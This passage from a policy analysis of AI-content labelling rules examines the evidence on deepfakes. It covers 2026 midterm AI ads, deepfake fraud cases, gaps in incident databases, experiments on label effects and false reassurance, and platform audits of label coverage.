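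Those counts are a poor guide to the present because American campaigns have used far more AI since 2024. The Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks political advertising, detected less than $50,000 of spending on AI-made ads in the 2024 cycle. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that by 11 October 2026 the project had found 220 such ads, with total spending of more than $137 million. After the November election, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) reported a total more than 3,000 times that of 2024, with 90% of the ads coming from Republican-affiliated groups.

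The Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) describes how the project finds AI ads. Staff follow news reports about them, search for ads with an AI disclaimer, and look for AI visuals among the ads they already track. The company AdImpact estimates the spending. The project calls its count an underestimate, because it is often hard to tell whether an ad used AI. In early September it had found 164 ads, 69% of them without a disclaimer. The true share without one is probably higher, because searching for disclaimers makes labelled ads easier to find.

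These figures measure the use of AI, which can be as innocent as a synthetic handshake in place of stock footage. Some of the ads went much further. Rogelberg describes one by Ken Paxton, the Republican Senate candidate in Texas, in which an AI version of his opponent, James Talarico, writes in a Bible with a crayon and delivers a fabricated monologue on God and gender. In another, from a conservative nonprofit, Talarico appears in a dress and sings a parody of a song from *The Sound of Music*. According to *AI ads skewed Talarico's words and positions* (Tuquero, 2026), people viewed that ad millions of times. It is unknown how many of them thought it was real, but probably few did.

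Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, looked back at the ads after the Republicans' heavy losses. Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates of the year, won his race. His win doesn't fit predictions that fakes would swing elections, but it is a poor test of the ads' effect, because he might have won by more without them or gained from a backlash against them. A fabricated monologue can also deceive a voter without changing her vote.

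A labelling rule could reach nearly all the viewers of such ads, because campaigns and their allies are easy to identify and have legal advice. Some sponsors already add a label. The Express Tribune's *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* describes an ad by the Republican Party's Senate campaign committee in which Talarico appears to say that radicalised white men are the country's greatest terrorist threat. He never filmed it, and the ad includes the words "AI-generated". But the script came from social media posts he had written years earlier, so a viewer who read the label would know that the video was artificial but not that the words were his.

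Travis Ridout, a co-director of the Wesleyan project, told Rogelberg that voters who recognise an ad as AI-generated may still be influenced by the misinformation in it, while others may stop believing anything. Incident records would not capture either effect. Experiments would be needed to test whether labels reduce them.

### Fraud and impersonation

When a fraud succeeds, the lost money shows that the fake deceived someone. In 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup transferred $25 million during a video conference that criminals had compromised with deepfakes. In 2025 thieves in Hong Kong cloned a finance manager's voice to authorise an $18.5 million cryptocurrency transfer. Both cases are in Romero-Moreno's *The enforced technical mandate*, a legal study from July 2026. They refute any claim that deepfakes have harmed nobody, though Masnick's point is more about the public being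 fooled than about corporate theft.

The Arup employee would not have seen a visible label, because the criminals wanted to hide that the video was synthetic. Machine-readable marks would have had a slightly better chance of alerting the employee, if the video-call software had checked for them and the criminals had not removed them.

Aggregate figures for deepfake fraud are much less reliable than the individual cases. Romero-Moreno gives an average loss of more than $500,000, citing a blog post by the company Brightside. Small losses seldom make the news, so an average of known cases is likely to be far above the typical loss. The same study cites a 2,665% rise in injection attacks, in which an attacker feeds synthetic video straight into an identity check instead of holding it up to a camera. That figure comes from iProov, which sells protection against these attacks. A projection that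 fraud will cost $58.3 billion by 2030 covers all fraud and doesn't estimate the share that involves deepfakes.

The most useful evidence for defenders of visible labels would be a case in which an identifiable business published realistic AI content without a label and customers were harmed by relying on it. The teleshopping video with synthetic customers, which the European Commission uses to illustrate the duty, could become such a case. The election databases and fraud reports are not designed to record these cases, so their absence there is not evidence that they are rare.

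### Testing the reply that successful deception leaves no report

Defenders answer the claim that the threat never materialized by arguing that a successful fake goes unrecognised, so a database of fakes consists mainly of failures. One reader of Kapoor and Narayanan raised this by asking them whether people make AI content that nobody knows is AI-generated. Another reader mocked the idea as hype, because it requires everyone to ignore the evidence and assume that the best fakes are out there unseen.

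Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how far each of them is right. Suppose that someone starts at even odds on whether AI fakes commonly deceive voters. Let *d* be the probability that the records would contain at least one proven case if such deception were common, and assume for now that they would contain none if it were rare. If the records turn out to be empty, the probability that deception is common becomes

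0.5 × (1 − *d*) / (0.5 × (1 − *d*) + 0.5), which simplifies to (1 − *d*) / (2 − *d*).

If a common harm would show up in the records 30% of the time, the probability that the harm is common despite an empty record is 0.7 / 1.7, or about 41%, so the empty record has hardly changed the estimate. If the harm would show up 95% of the time, the probability is 0.05 / 1.05, or about 5%, and the critics are very probably right.

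A missing record never raises the probability that the fakes are working above the starting 50%. Defenders may call it weak evidence against their view, but they cannot call it a sign that the fakes are working.

The reply also depends on deception being very well hidden. Suppose "common" means 100 separate cases, each with the same small, independent chance of reaching the records.

| Chance that any one case reaches the records | Chance that the records hold at least one | Probability that deception is common, if they hold none |
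|---|---|---|
| 0.36% | 30% | 41% |
| 1% | 63% | 27% |
| 3% | 95% | 5% |

Even if 97 out of 100 successful deceptions go unnoticed, a completely empty record is strong evidence that there were not 100 of them. The defender therefore has to claim that practically all successful fakes escape notice, not just most. That may be true of fakes that target voters, who rarely learn that they were misled and have nobody to report it to, but it is hard to believe of fakes that cost companies millions. An empty record is weaker evidence if the cases are hidden for a shared reason, for example if all 100 fakes circulate in private chats that no researcher can see.

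Incident records can also include false cases. Kapoor and Narayanan found that WIRED had filed a video with a hired actor as AI-generated. Such errors make a record weaker evidence for either side. Suppose that faulty entries would produce an apparent case 20% of the time even if deception were rare. With *d* at 30%, the probability would then fall only to 47% if the record were empty and rise only to 60% if it contained a case.

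### Who keeps the records

*d* depends on who is looking for cases and where. Journalists and academics run most of the election databases, and they find fakes largely because somebody has already noticed them. Masnick's observation that people have rightly called out most AI-altered content has a similar limit, because he could not have counted the content that nobody called out.

The same problem affects *Kohls v. Bonta*, the challenge to California's election deepfake laws. Alvarez, the state's expert, cites the Purdue database as evidence that deepfakes are a problem. Ayers, the plaintiffs' expert, cites it as evidence that they are not a substantial one, because corrections by other users already deal with them. But the database includes only fakes that somebody has identified, so the corrections to many of its entries are weak evidence of how often fakes in general are corrected. The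 database gives Alvarez little support either, because an entry shows that a fake circulated but not whether it changed anyone's mind.

Some incident monitors include claims of harm that their evidence doesn't support. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a public monitor of AI incidents. The AI-written summary of a March 2026 entry, *AI Deepfakes Used to Mislead Voters in 2026 US Midterm Campaigns*, states that the campaign ads are eroding voter trust. The explanation for classifying the event as an incident refers to "voter deception", but the only support it gives is that campaigns used AI to misrepresent candidates. Such entries are evidence that the ads ran, but not that they deceived voters.

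Agreement between databases is also weaker evidence when they share sources. Kapoor and Narayanan were surprised by how few deepfakes WIRED had found and acknowledged that many could be missing. They took some comfort from the German Marshall Fund's list, which had 133 entries although the Fund had started collecting in September 2023. If four databases searched independently, and each had a 30% chance of catching a common harm, four empty records would lower the probability that the harm is common from 50% to 19%. If all four depended on the same press reports, it would fall only to 41%. Real databases are probably somewhere between these cases, since the Wesleyan project, for example, uses news reports but also watches the ads itself.

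Incident records probably miss more AI content away from national television. The Texas Tribune found AI videos in races further down the ballot, which fewer reporters cover. Romero-Moreno points to encrypted messaging, where synthetic content spreads without moderation. Javaid's *Postmortem of AI ads* (2026) reports that data AI companies gathered during the midterms will help aim future ads at very narrow audiences. An ad that only a few hundred people see is less likely to reach a fact-checker. A reader complained that Kapoor and Narayanan had ignored AI images that purported to show disaster relief collapsing and that Republican politicians had begged their constituents to stop sharing. The security researcher Bruce Schneier told PolitiFact that AI did not drive the falsehoods about hurricane relief, so the omission may not have mattered much. It still shows that a list of election cases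 can leave out a widely seen fake.

A fake of a Senate candidate on television is the opposite case. Her opponent paid for it, and her staff will see it within hours and have a strong reason to expose it. If viewers regularly mistook such ads for real footage, some evidence would probably have surfaced by now, such as a poll or voters repeating the invented quotation to reporters. Masnick's claim is therefore strongest for prominent political fakes and weakest for private messages and small audiences. This is a problem for defenders of visible labels, because a labelling duty is also easiest to enforce on prominent ads from known sponsors, while the fakes most likely to be missing from the records come largely from people who would not comply.

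Fraud records are incomplete for a different reason. The victim usually finds out, but a company may prefer not to tell customers and shareholders that it paid a thief. An Arup executive has spoken publicly about the firm's loss, but we can't tell how many other companies have kept quiet.

### From a case to a rate

The Arup case shows that a deepfake can persuade an employee to send millions to criminals. Estimating how common deceptive AI content is requires knowing what share of cases gets recorded, which nobody has measured. The 35 deceptive political items in WIRED's collection would imply about 117 worldwide if it caught 30% of them, and 3,500 if it caught 1%. For the same reason, although half of WIRED's cases involved no intent to deceive, the proportion may differ for political AI content as a whole. Auditing a random sample of posts would give a better estimate, provided the auditors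 could recognise unmarked AI content.

Incident records are even less useful for judging whether a label would have prevented the harm. Most describe events without a label and a few describe events with one, but none show the same event both ways. Comparing the roughly three in ten midterm ads that carried a disclaimer with the rest would not answer the question, because the Wesleyan project recorded who paid for the ads and what they spent, but not what viewers believed. Sponsors who choose to disclose may also make tamer ads. A fair comparison requires showing the same ad to similar groups of people, with and without the label.

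## Experiments on AI content and on labels

Researchers have made this kind of comparison many times since 2023, though usually with social media posts or written arguments instead of campaign ads. Because they assign people to the two groups at random, any difference in belief too large to be due to chance must come from the label. Other experiments use no labels and test whether people can recognise AI content and how far it misleads them.

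### Recognising and believing fakes

In late 2024 a blogger posted 50 pictures, 26 of them AI-generated, and asked readers which ones a human had made. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) analysed the answers of 11,123 people in *Beauty Is Human*. The median respondent got 60% right, against about 50% expected by chance, and all were volunteers who knew they were looking for AI pictures. Respondents thought a human had made their own favourite 76.6% of the time, while others thought so of the same pictures only 54.6% of the time, so people seem more likely to mistake an AI picture for human work if they like it. Chen and colleagues also cite a survey of 3,002 people in three countries, most of whom were guessing whether images, audio and text came from people or machines. LeeYouk (2026), in *Unspectacular Feed*, cites a meta-analysis, a pooled study of earlier research, which found that detection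 was not significantly better than chance.

Telling people to look for a fake does not help them much to find it. In *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, participants watched five videos after being told that at least one was a deepfake. Only 21.6% selected only the deepfake, compared with the 20% expected from choosing one video at random. Nearly half selected more than one video, so the warning may also have made them doubt genuine footage.

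If viewers cannot tell whether content is AI-generated, they need to be told, which is a reason for labels. But viewers can fail to recognise AI content without being harmed, as is usually the case when someone mistakes a synthetic sunset for a photograph.

It is less clear whether AI fakes mislead people more than older methods do. *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* (2025) describes an experiment in which 443 people encountered fabricated political scandals as homemade deepfake videos, synthetic audio or text. The deepfakes gave some people false memories of the scandals and in some cases cut reported voting intention by up to 20%, but they were not consistently more effective than plain text. A lawmaker concerned only with the harm that AI adds should therefore count much less than the videos' full effect.

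*The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) compared a deepfake with a real recording of the same scene. The researchers filmed an actor as John Carter, a fictional local official who admits in a bar to taking a bribe, then swapped in another actor's face to make the deepfake. Of the people who saw the deepfake without a warning, 86.5% judged Carter guilty and gave the video as a reason. The figure was 89.7% for the real recording and 10.4% for a version in which slot machine noise hid the confession. The groups were small, at 37 to 48 people each, but the deepfake was about as persuasive as the real recording.

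A result like this shows that a well-made fake can convince most people who watch it attentively with little else to go on. The harm outside the laboratory also depends on how many people see the fake, how many of them hear a denial and how many act on what they believe, and the experiment cannot measure any of these. Experiments therefore raise *p*, the probability that the harm is real, but provide almost no evidence about *H*, its size.

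### The liar's dividend

Convincing fakes also help people who want to dismiss genuine footage as fake, because the public knows that fakes can look real. This benefit is called the liar's dividend. Masnick considers such denials a bigger problem than the fakes themselves, though he thinks they usually fail.

Clark and Lewandowsky found that a false warning can discredit a real recording, but not reliably. When participants were warned that the genuine bribery video had been "identified and flagged as a deepfake", the share who judged Carter guilty on the strength of the video fell from 89.7% to 65.8%. In a later experiment with a fictional vegan influencer who confesses to eating a burger, the same false warning lowered the share only from 83.3% to 78.9%. The changes in her perceived guilt and in the video's perceived fakeness were not statistically significant.

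The warning in both experiments seemed to come from the platform. A politician's own denial would probably be less credible, so the results may overstate what a liar can gain without the platform's support. They are more relevant to cases where the platform labels a real recording "AI-generated" by mistake. If viewers trust the labelling system, a real recording without a label is harder to dismiss, but a mistaken label supports the liar's denial and appears to come from a neutral source.

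Participants in other groups read only a general reminder that deepfakes exist. The reminder lowered the average rating of Carter's guilt, on a scale from −3 to +3, from 2.14 to 0.73 for the deepfake and from 2.18 to 1.49 for the real video, even though it did not make people more likely to call either video fake. Lawmakers might try to counter false reassurance with a public campaign explaining that unlabelled content can be fake, but such a campaign could similarly make people believe genuine footage less.

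### Labels on true and false posts

An earlier study of labels on AI images used only misleading posts, so it could not detect harm to other posts. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues designed *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2026) to detect such harm. In April 2025 they recruited 1,354 people online, about half in the United States and half in the EU, and showed them all the same 24 simulated social media posts, each with an image and a caption that made a claim. Twelve images were human-made and twelve were AI-generated, and half the claims in each group were false. One false post used an AI image to support the claim that a migrant mob had stormed a hospital in Birmingham. Another used a real photograph to support the claim that a previously unknown species had appeared in Chernobyl.

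Crossing the two factors matters because labels describe only the image. If every AI image had come with a false claim, a participant who distrusted all labelled posts would have appeared to judge the claims very well.

The researchers divided participants into three groups. The control group saw no labels. In the labelling group, every AI image had the words "AI-Generated" in its top corner. In the mislabelling group, two of the six posts of each kind were labelled incorrectly, so some AI images had no label and some human-made ones did. For each post, participants said yes or no when asked if they believed the claim, and rated their confidence.

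Labels might have improved people's judgement by making them think harder about every post, or at least about the labelled ones. Höltervennhoff and colleagues also predicted a worse outcome, in which people rely on the label, disbelieving posts that carry it and believing the rest. The results mostly fit this prediction. The table compares the two groups that saw labels, combined, with the control group.

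| Type of post | Correct judgements when labels were in use | Approximate change |
|---|---|---|
| False claim, AI image | More | +3 percentage points |
| True claim, AI image | Fewer | −5 points |
| False claim, human-made image | Fewer | −3 points |
| True claim, human-made image | No clear difference | Under 1 point |

The sizes are rough because they are calculated from the rounded coefficients of the study's statistical model for a typical participant and post. For false claims with AI images, Höltervennhoff and colleagues report the rates directly. Participants judged these claims correctly 84.9% of the time when the image had a label and 82.1% when it did not. The label therefore reduced the error rate from 17.9% to 15.1%, preventing roughly one mistake in six.

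Accuracy on its own can mislead, because someone who disbelieves everything gets every false claim right. The researchers therefore also calculated sensitivity, written *d′*, which separates the ability to tell true from false from a general readiness to answer "true". Let *T* be the share of true claims that a participant believes and *F* the share of false claims that the same participant believes. Then

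*d′* = z(*T*) − z(*F*),

where z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, counted in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. Someone who believes 84% of the true claims and 16% of the false ones scores about 2. Someone who believes true and false claims equally often scores 0, whether that person is gullible or suspicious.

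Average sensitivity was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them. Given how sceptical the participants were overall, this corresponds to believing about 41% of true claims and 24% of false ones without labels, and about 40% and 25% with them. The difference is tiny and was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.046). It is weak evidence that labels made people worse at telling true claims from false ones overall, but better evidence that labels didn't make them better at it. The changes on particular kinds of post are much more firmly established, but they largely cancel out in the average.

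People kept relying on the labels when a third of them were wrong, and had little idea which ones were wrong. In the mislabelling group, 72% said they had noticed unlabelled AI images, but so did 67.3% of the labelling group, which was shown none. Labels did not change people's confidence in their answers.

Höltervennhoff and colleagues conclude that where labels are in use, people are more likely to fall for AI fakes that lack one, but their comparison supports this less firmly than their other findings. The mislabelling group did worse than the labelling group on false claims with AI images, but it saw a third of those images without labels. The missing labels alone could explain the gap, even if people did not place extra trust in unlabelled fakes. The experiment's evidence of false reassurance is therefore strongest for human-made images, where people who saw labels elsewhere in the feed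 did worse than people who saw no labels.

The design has other limits. Too few suitable posts in circulation illustrated a true claim with an AI image, so the researchers rewrote the captions of false posts to make them true. Some participants may have doubted these posts because they saw no reason for a real news story to have a synthetic picture.

### How much protection a label gives

The gain of about one mistake in six fits earlier work on images. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments run in late 2023 with a total of 7,579 Americans. Each person saw one post with an image that fact-checkers or journalists had identified as AI-generated and misleading, and later answered whether the post's claim was true, for instance whether Joe Biden had converted to Buddhism.

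In the October experiment, the process label "AI-Generated" lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile of belief to about the 44th. "Manipulated" and "False", which are closer to harm labels, lowered it by 0.27 and 0.23. In the December experiment, a label that combined AI origin with a warning that the image could mislead lowered belief by 0.34. But naming AI as the source had little effect on whether people said they would share or like the post.

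In Wittenberg and colleagues' experiments, participants said that every label, including the plain process label, helped them at least somewhat to judge whether the content was true. So people seem to read a process label as a mild harm label. That causes no problem when every labelled post is false, as in these experiments, but it would explain why Höltervennhoff's participants became less likely to believe true claims. A harm label avoids this problem only if somebody has first checked the claim, and Article 50 does not require deployers to do that before labelling a deepfake.

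Blunter warnings protect people better. Clark and Lewandowsky's specific warning, read before the video with an explanation of deepfakes, cut the share of people who judged Carter guilty from 86.5% to 47.1%. Since 10.4% judged him guilty without hearing the confession, the warning removed about half of the deepfake's effect. Troublingly, the remaining effect isn't just due to people who doubted the warning. Across the three experiments, between 45% and 54% of those who accepted that the video was fake still relied on it.

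The fictional setting may explain part of this. A participant who knows that John Carter does not exist might accept his confession as part of the story, as a cinema audience accepts that a character committed a murder. But Petrova (2026), in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, reports that deepfakes of politicians lowered support for them even among viewers who suspected the videos were fake, and that fact-checks did not fully repair the damage. Discrediting the speaker doesn't seem to make a warning more effective, judging by *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, a study of a fake witness who accuses someone of a crime.

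The kinds of labels that platforms use may have little effect. In *Human or AI?*, Lockhart and Tessono (2025) tested several label designs in a mock Facebook feed with 2,472 residents of Canada in autumn 2024. Small labels had no meaningful effect on trust or sharing. The only design that significantly reduced exposure was a full-screen label that hid the content until the user dismissed it, and no platform used one at the time.

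### Why some studies find no effect

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, tested written arguments instead of images. They asked 1,601 Americans for their views on one of four little-discussed policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. Everyone then read an AI-written message in favour of the policy. Some were told that an expert AI model had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and some were told nothing about the author. According to the study's 2025 preprint, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the messages in June 2024, so the model is now more than two years old.

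The messages moved support by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale, and the labels made no significant difference. People who saw the AI label moved 0.11 points more than people who saw no label, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.73 points less to 1.96 points more. That interval is consistent with a label that removes up to 18% of the persuasive effect, so the result does not prove that labels do nothing, though it is often taken that way. Labels on AI images prevented one mistake in six, which is a similar proportion, so the two results are compatible. Of the people who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed it, so it did not simply go unnoticed.

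The researchers had corrected any factual errors in the messages, so readers who were persuaded despite the label were persuaded by accurate information. A label does no damage if it leaves a sound argument as convincing as before, and the experiment can't show whether the label would have made a dishonest argument less convincing. The label's wording may also have helped the AI, since "expert AI model" is more flattering than "AI-generated".

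*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) drew its 3,861 participants from a panel recruited from random British addresses, which makes them more representative than volunteers on a survey website. In mid-2024 each person read an article about universal basic income laid out like a BBC News page. For half of them, the article ended with a sentence stating that ChatGPT had generated the report. The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale, about 4% of the range, and slightly reduced interest in the policy. It did not change support for the policy or general concern about misinformation. *From AI labels to trust* found that a label made AI videos seem less authentic but did not directly affect trust or the intention to share.

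In the British results, the label lowered perceived accuracy less among the half of participants who had first read a short explanation of generative AI. The estimates imply a drop of roughly 0.08 points for this half and 0.24 for the rest. If explanation or familiarity softens the reaction, labels will harm honest publishers less as AI becomes ordinary, but they will probably also give less protection against fakes.

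The studies disagree less than their headlines suggest because they measure different things. An image in a news post is evidence that something happened, so learning that it is synthetic removes a reason to believe the claim. The strength of a policy argument doesn't depend much on who wrote it. This difference gives some support to Article 50, which treats images more strictly than text.

In a 2026 study, Lin and Zhang showed 433 people correct and false social media posts about science, with and without an AI label. The label made the correct posts less credible and, according to The Debrief, could make the false ones more credible. If that held generally, *e*, the share of harm that a label prevents, would be negative for such posts, and the rule would do harm even before counting its effects on unlabelled content. But this is a single study of text posts on one subject, and the image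 experiments point the other way, so the result suggests a possible risk rather than a reliable estimate of *e*.

### Where the worry about unlabelled content comes from

The idea that labels could make people trust unlabelled content more is older than the debate about AI. In 2020 the psychologist Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found in experiments that when some false stories carried a fact-checking warning, people believed the unlabelled ones more, apparently because they assumed that these had passed a check. They called this the "implied truth effect". Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026), in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, note that the effect persists when researchers explain the labelling policy to participants. Wittenberg and colleagues call the equivalent risk for AI labels "implied authenticity".

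Some of the extra trust in unlabelled images is reasonable, because labelling some AI-generated images makes an unlabelled one less likely to be AI-generated. Suppose a feed has 100 images, of which 20 are AI-generated, and companies label 12 of those. The chance that an unlabelled image is AI-generated falls from 20% to 9% (8 of 88).

But suppose that 5 of the 20 AI images are meant to deceive, and that none of their makers adds a label. Before the rule, a viewer's chance of meeting a deceptive AI image was 5 in 100. Among the unlabelled images it is now 5 in 88, or 5.7%. The chance has risen because only harmless images were labelled, so a viewer would be wrong to conclude that unlabelled images are less likely to deceive. That conclusion is also wrong for false claims made with real photographs, since no AI label would ever apply to them.

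Researchers still disagree about whether viewers draw this conclusion. Höltervennhoff and colleagues found that they did with images, but Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi found no such effect in an experiment on labelled news headlines. Höltervennhoff and colleagues suggest that text and images may work differently. Distraction could also explain their finding, because people who are busy watching for AI may pay less attention to older tricks, such as a real photograph with a false caption.

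Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, designed an experiment to test whether seeing labelled AI images makes unlabelled images seem more authentic. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), a study of labelling on social media platforms, cites their work both among research that found labels helpful and among research that found drawbacks, such as greater belief in misleading AI content that has no label. So far, at least one careful experiment with images has found false reassurance, and at least one with text has not.

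### What honest content loses

Labels can also harm people who use AI honestly. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of suspicion in online book reviews, cites 13 preregistered experiments with more than 3,000 participants in which disclosing AI use lowered trust. LeeYouk adds that trust fell whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory. In another experiment, 565 people rated identical paintings lower for beauty and meaning when they were labelled as AI-made.

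This penalty seems to depend on context. In an experiment that Mitrevska and colleagues describe, people read the same Airbnb host profiles, attributed either to a human or to AI. They trusted the "AI" profiles less only if they believed they were seeing a mixture of human and AI profiles. A labelling rule makes that mixture visible, so it could create the conditions for the penalty.

Not every study finds a penalty for AI labels. In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) gave each of 254 people one of two very short stories, with a label saying it was written by a human, a label saying it was written by AI, or no label. The label had no reliable effect on ratings of enjoyment, creativity or originality, although people with a better opinion of AI were more willing to recommend the stories labelled as AI-written. A sample of this size could easily miss a small penalty.

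It is debatable whether a lower rating counts as a loss. A buyer who likes a painting less after learning that a machine made it may care about human effort, in which case the label serves that preference. Someone who stops believing a true report because of its illustration has been misled. Only this second reaction clearly belongs in *C*, the losses that labelling causes whether or not the harm is real. The five-point drop for true claims with AI images in Höltervennhoff's study is the most direct evidence of this reaction.

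Lower ratings can also weaken the labelling rule. *Drowning in AI Slop* cites studies in which engagement fell for labelled content, which gives creators a reason not to disclose. Each creator who stops labelling adds to the unlabelled AI content that viewers may wrongly trust.

### Putting the results into the threshold

A labelling rule is worth passing when *p* exceeds *C* / (*H* × (*e* − *r*)), where *r* is the share of harm that false reassurance adds. Experiments on labels estimate *e*, *r* and the part of *C* that falls on honest content. They don't measure compliance costs or the burden on speech.

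The earlier worked example assumed that labelled content causes a fifth of the €100 million total harm and that a label halves that share, so *e* was 0.10. Clark and Lewandowsky's explicit warning did remove about half of a deepfake's effect. But if a small "AI-Generated" label prevents only one mistake in six, *e* falls to about 0.03. If the harm is real, the rule then saves about €3 million a year, roughly what it costs, before counting any harm from false reassurance.

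The figure for *r* is much less certain. In Höltervennhoff's experiment, belief in false claims with human-made images rose by about three percentage points from a little under 30%, or roughly a tenth. If unlabelled AI fakes gained believers at the same rate and caused four fifths of the harm, *r* would be 0.08, and the rule would do more harm than good at any *p*. Nobody has measured that rate cleanly for AI fakes, and Altay and Gilardi's result suggests it could be close to zero for text.

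Human-made fakes also matter, even though the rule doesn't target them. If they outnumber AI fakes by seven to one, as in the News Literacy Project's tally of the 2024 American campaign, a label that stops three in a hundred viewers from being fooled by each AI fake could cause another three in a hundred to be fooled by each of the seven human-made ones. This estimate is crude because the tally covers one election and the side effect was measured in one experiment, but it shows why a small side effect on a large body of content can outweigh a benefit of the same size on a small one.

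Survey experiments probably exaggerate how much people notice labels. Höltervennhoff's participants learned about the labelling system before they began, and some of Wittenberg's admitted that they had overlooked the label even when looking at a single post. People who scroll past a label gain no protection from it and are also unlikely to read anything into its absence, so *e* and *r* should both be smaller in a real feed, while the costs of compliance would be the same.

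The participants were also on guard, because Höltervennhoff and colleagues had told them the task was to identify false claims. Even without labels, they rejected 82.1% of the false claims with AI images, which left labels little room to help. Someone looking at a phone who isn't expecting false claims might gain more from a label, if it is large enough to see.

Age is another weakness of the evidence. Wittenberg's images date from 2023, and the British and Canadian studies from 2024, when fakes were less realistic and the public knew less about AI. Clark and Lewandowsky found that most people who recognised a deepfake cited flaws in the video, and only a minority mentioned the warning. Today's fakes have fewer flaws to notice, so labels may now help viewers more than these experiments suggest.

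Repeated exposure is the hardest thing to reproduce in a ten-minute survey. Wittenberg and colleagues note that labels may become less effective as people see more of them. False reassurance could instead grow with exposure, since viewers need time to learn that AI content usually carries a label before a missing one means anything to them. An experiment that tests people in their first few minutes with a new label might therefore record *e* near its highest and *r* near its lowest.

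## AI labels in use

In most of the experiments on images, every AI image shown to the labelled group carried a label. Platforms label far fewer, so the effect of labels outside the laboratory depends heavily on coverage, the share of AI-generated content subject to a labelling rule that is actually labelled. The best coverage figures come from the period before August 2026, when large platforms had promised to label AI content but EU law did not yet require it.

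### How many AI posts carry a label

For an audit published in October 2025, the online publication Indicator shared 516 posts containing AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms labelled only 169 of them, about a third. Pinterest labelled the largest share, 55%. Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own generators, and TikTok labelled only the AI videos made with its in-app tool.

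Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest now labelled 67% of them, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 and was the only platform that had not improved.

A platform can add a label automatically only if the generator marks the file and the platform keeps the mark during upload, checks for that kind of mark, and shows the result to users. Testers have found failures at each of these points. Meta did not seem to be adding Content Credentials, the signed metadata that the industry coalition C2PA promotes, although Meta sits on the coalition's steering committee. It recorded the AI origin in another metadata field, according to IPTC, a standards body for the news industry. Instagram recognised some of the resulting images, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube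 did not. When The Washington Post uploaded an AI video, none of the platforms it tested kept the Content Credentials, according to the AI Incident Database. Only YouTube showed any notice, and viewers had to open the video's description to find it.

Labels that users add themselves can be just as hard to see. The research group AI Forensics examined search results in June 2025 and found labels on about half of TikTok's AI images, often buried in a long list of hashtags. On Instagram, it found labels on 3 of 13 AI posts (23%), a small sample.

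These tests mostly involved ordinary content. Science Feedback's *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe* covers misleading posts that were already circulating. In October 2025 fact-checkers examined samples from six platforms in France, Spain, Poland and Slovakia, weighted by how many people had seen each post. AI images or video appeared in 24% of the misleading posts on TikTok and 19% of those on YouTube. Only 16.5% of the misleading AI posts across all platforms carried a visible label, about half the rate in Indicator's audit that month. The true rate is probably lower, because fact-checkers recognise AI content more easily when it has a label. The misleading AI posts had about 34 million views. This shows that misleading AI content reaches large audiences without a label, but not that anyone believed it, so it remains unclear whether the threat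 materialized.

There is very little public evidence of how well China's labelling measures work. Coverage might be higher there, because the measures have applied since September 2025 and bind more parties than Article 50. Platforms and end users have duties as well as AI providers, according to Verfassungsblog's *The Problems with “General Purpose AI Detectability”* (2026). Billo's *Platform AI labeling in 2026*, a vendor's guide for advertisers, mentions that on 28 April 2026 the Chinese internet regulator warned three AI services run by ByteDance, TikTok's owner, about missing labels and ordered them to fix the problem. If so, the regulator is enforcing the measures, and one of the country's largest technology companies was still breaking them almost eight months after they took effect. The warning doesn't show what share of AI content is labelled, and nobody seems to have repeated Indicator's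 test on Chinese platforms.

### What a missing label tells a viewer

Let *a* be the share of posts that are AI-made and *c* the coverage. Labelled posts make up *a* × *c* of the feed, and unlabelled AI posts make up *a* × (1 − *c*). The chance that an unlabelled post is AI-made is therefore

*a* × (1 − *c*) / (1 − *a* × *c*).

If 30% of posts are AI-made and 30% of those carry a label, the chance that an unlabelled post is AI-made is 0.21 / 0.91, or about 23%. The table also assumes that 30% of posts are AI-made, and uses the label coverage that Indicator found on each platform. Indicator's test posts were not a random sample of AI content, so the figures are only a rough guide.

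| Coverage | Where Indicator found roughly this coverage | Chance that an unlabelled post is AI-made |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Nowhere | 30% |
| 14% | Instagram, March 2026 | 27% |
| 30% | All five platforms together, October 2025 | 23% |
| 50% | YouTube, March 2026 | 18% |
| 67% | LinkedIn and Pinterest, March 2026 | 12% |
| 90% | Nowhere | 4% |

If 30% of posts are AI-made and 30% of those are labelled, a viewer who assumes that unlabelled posts are human-made is wrong about nearly one in four of them. If 90% of the AI-made posts are labelled, the viewer is wrong about roughly one in 25. About 59% must be labelled for the chance that an unlabelled post is AI-made to fall to 15%, half the overall rate.

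As in the earlier example of 100 images, higher coverage does not necessarily protect viewers from deceptive posts, because honest users are more likely to add labels. Science Feedback sampled TikTok posts on matters of public interest and found that about 25% were misleading. Of those, 24% contained AI content, so about 6 in every 100 sampled posts were misleading AI posts. At 16.5% coverage, about one of those six has a label.

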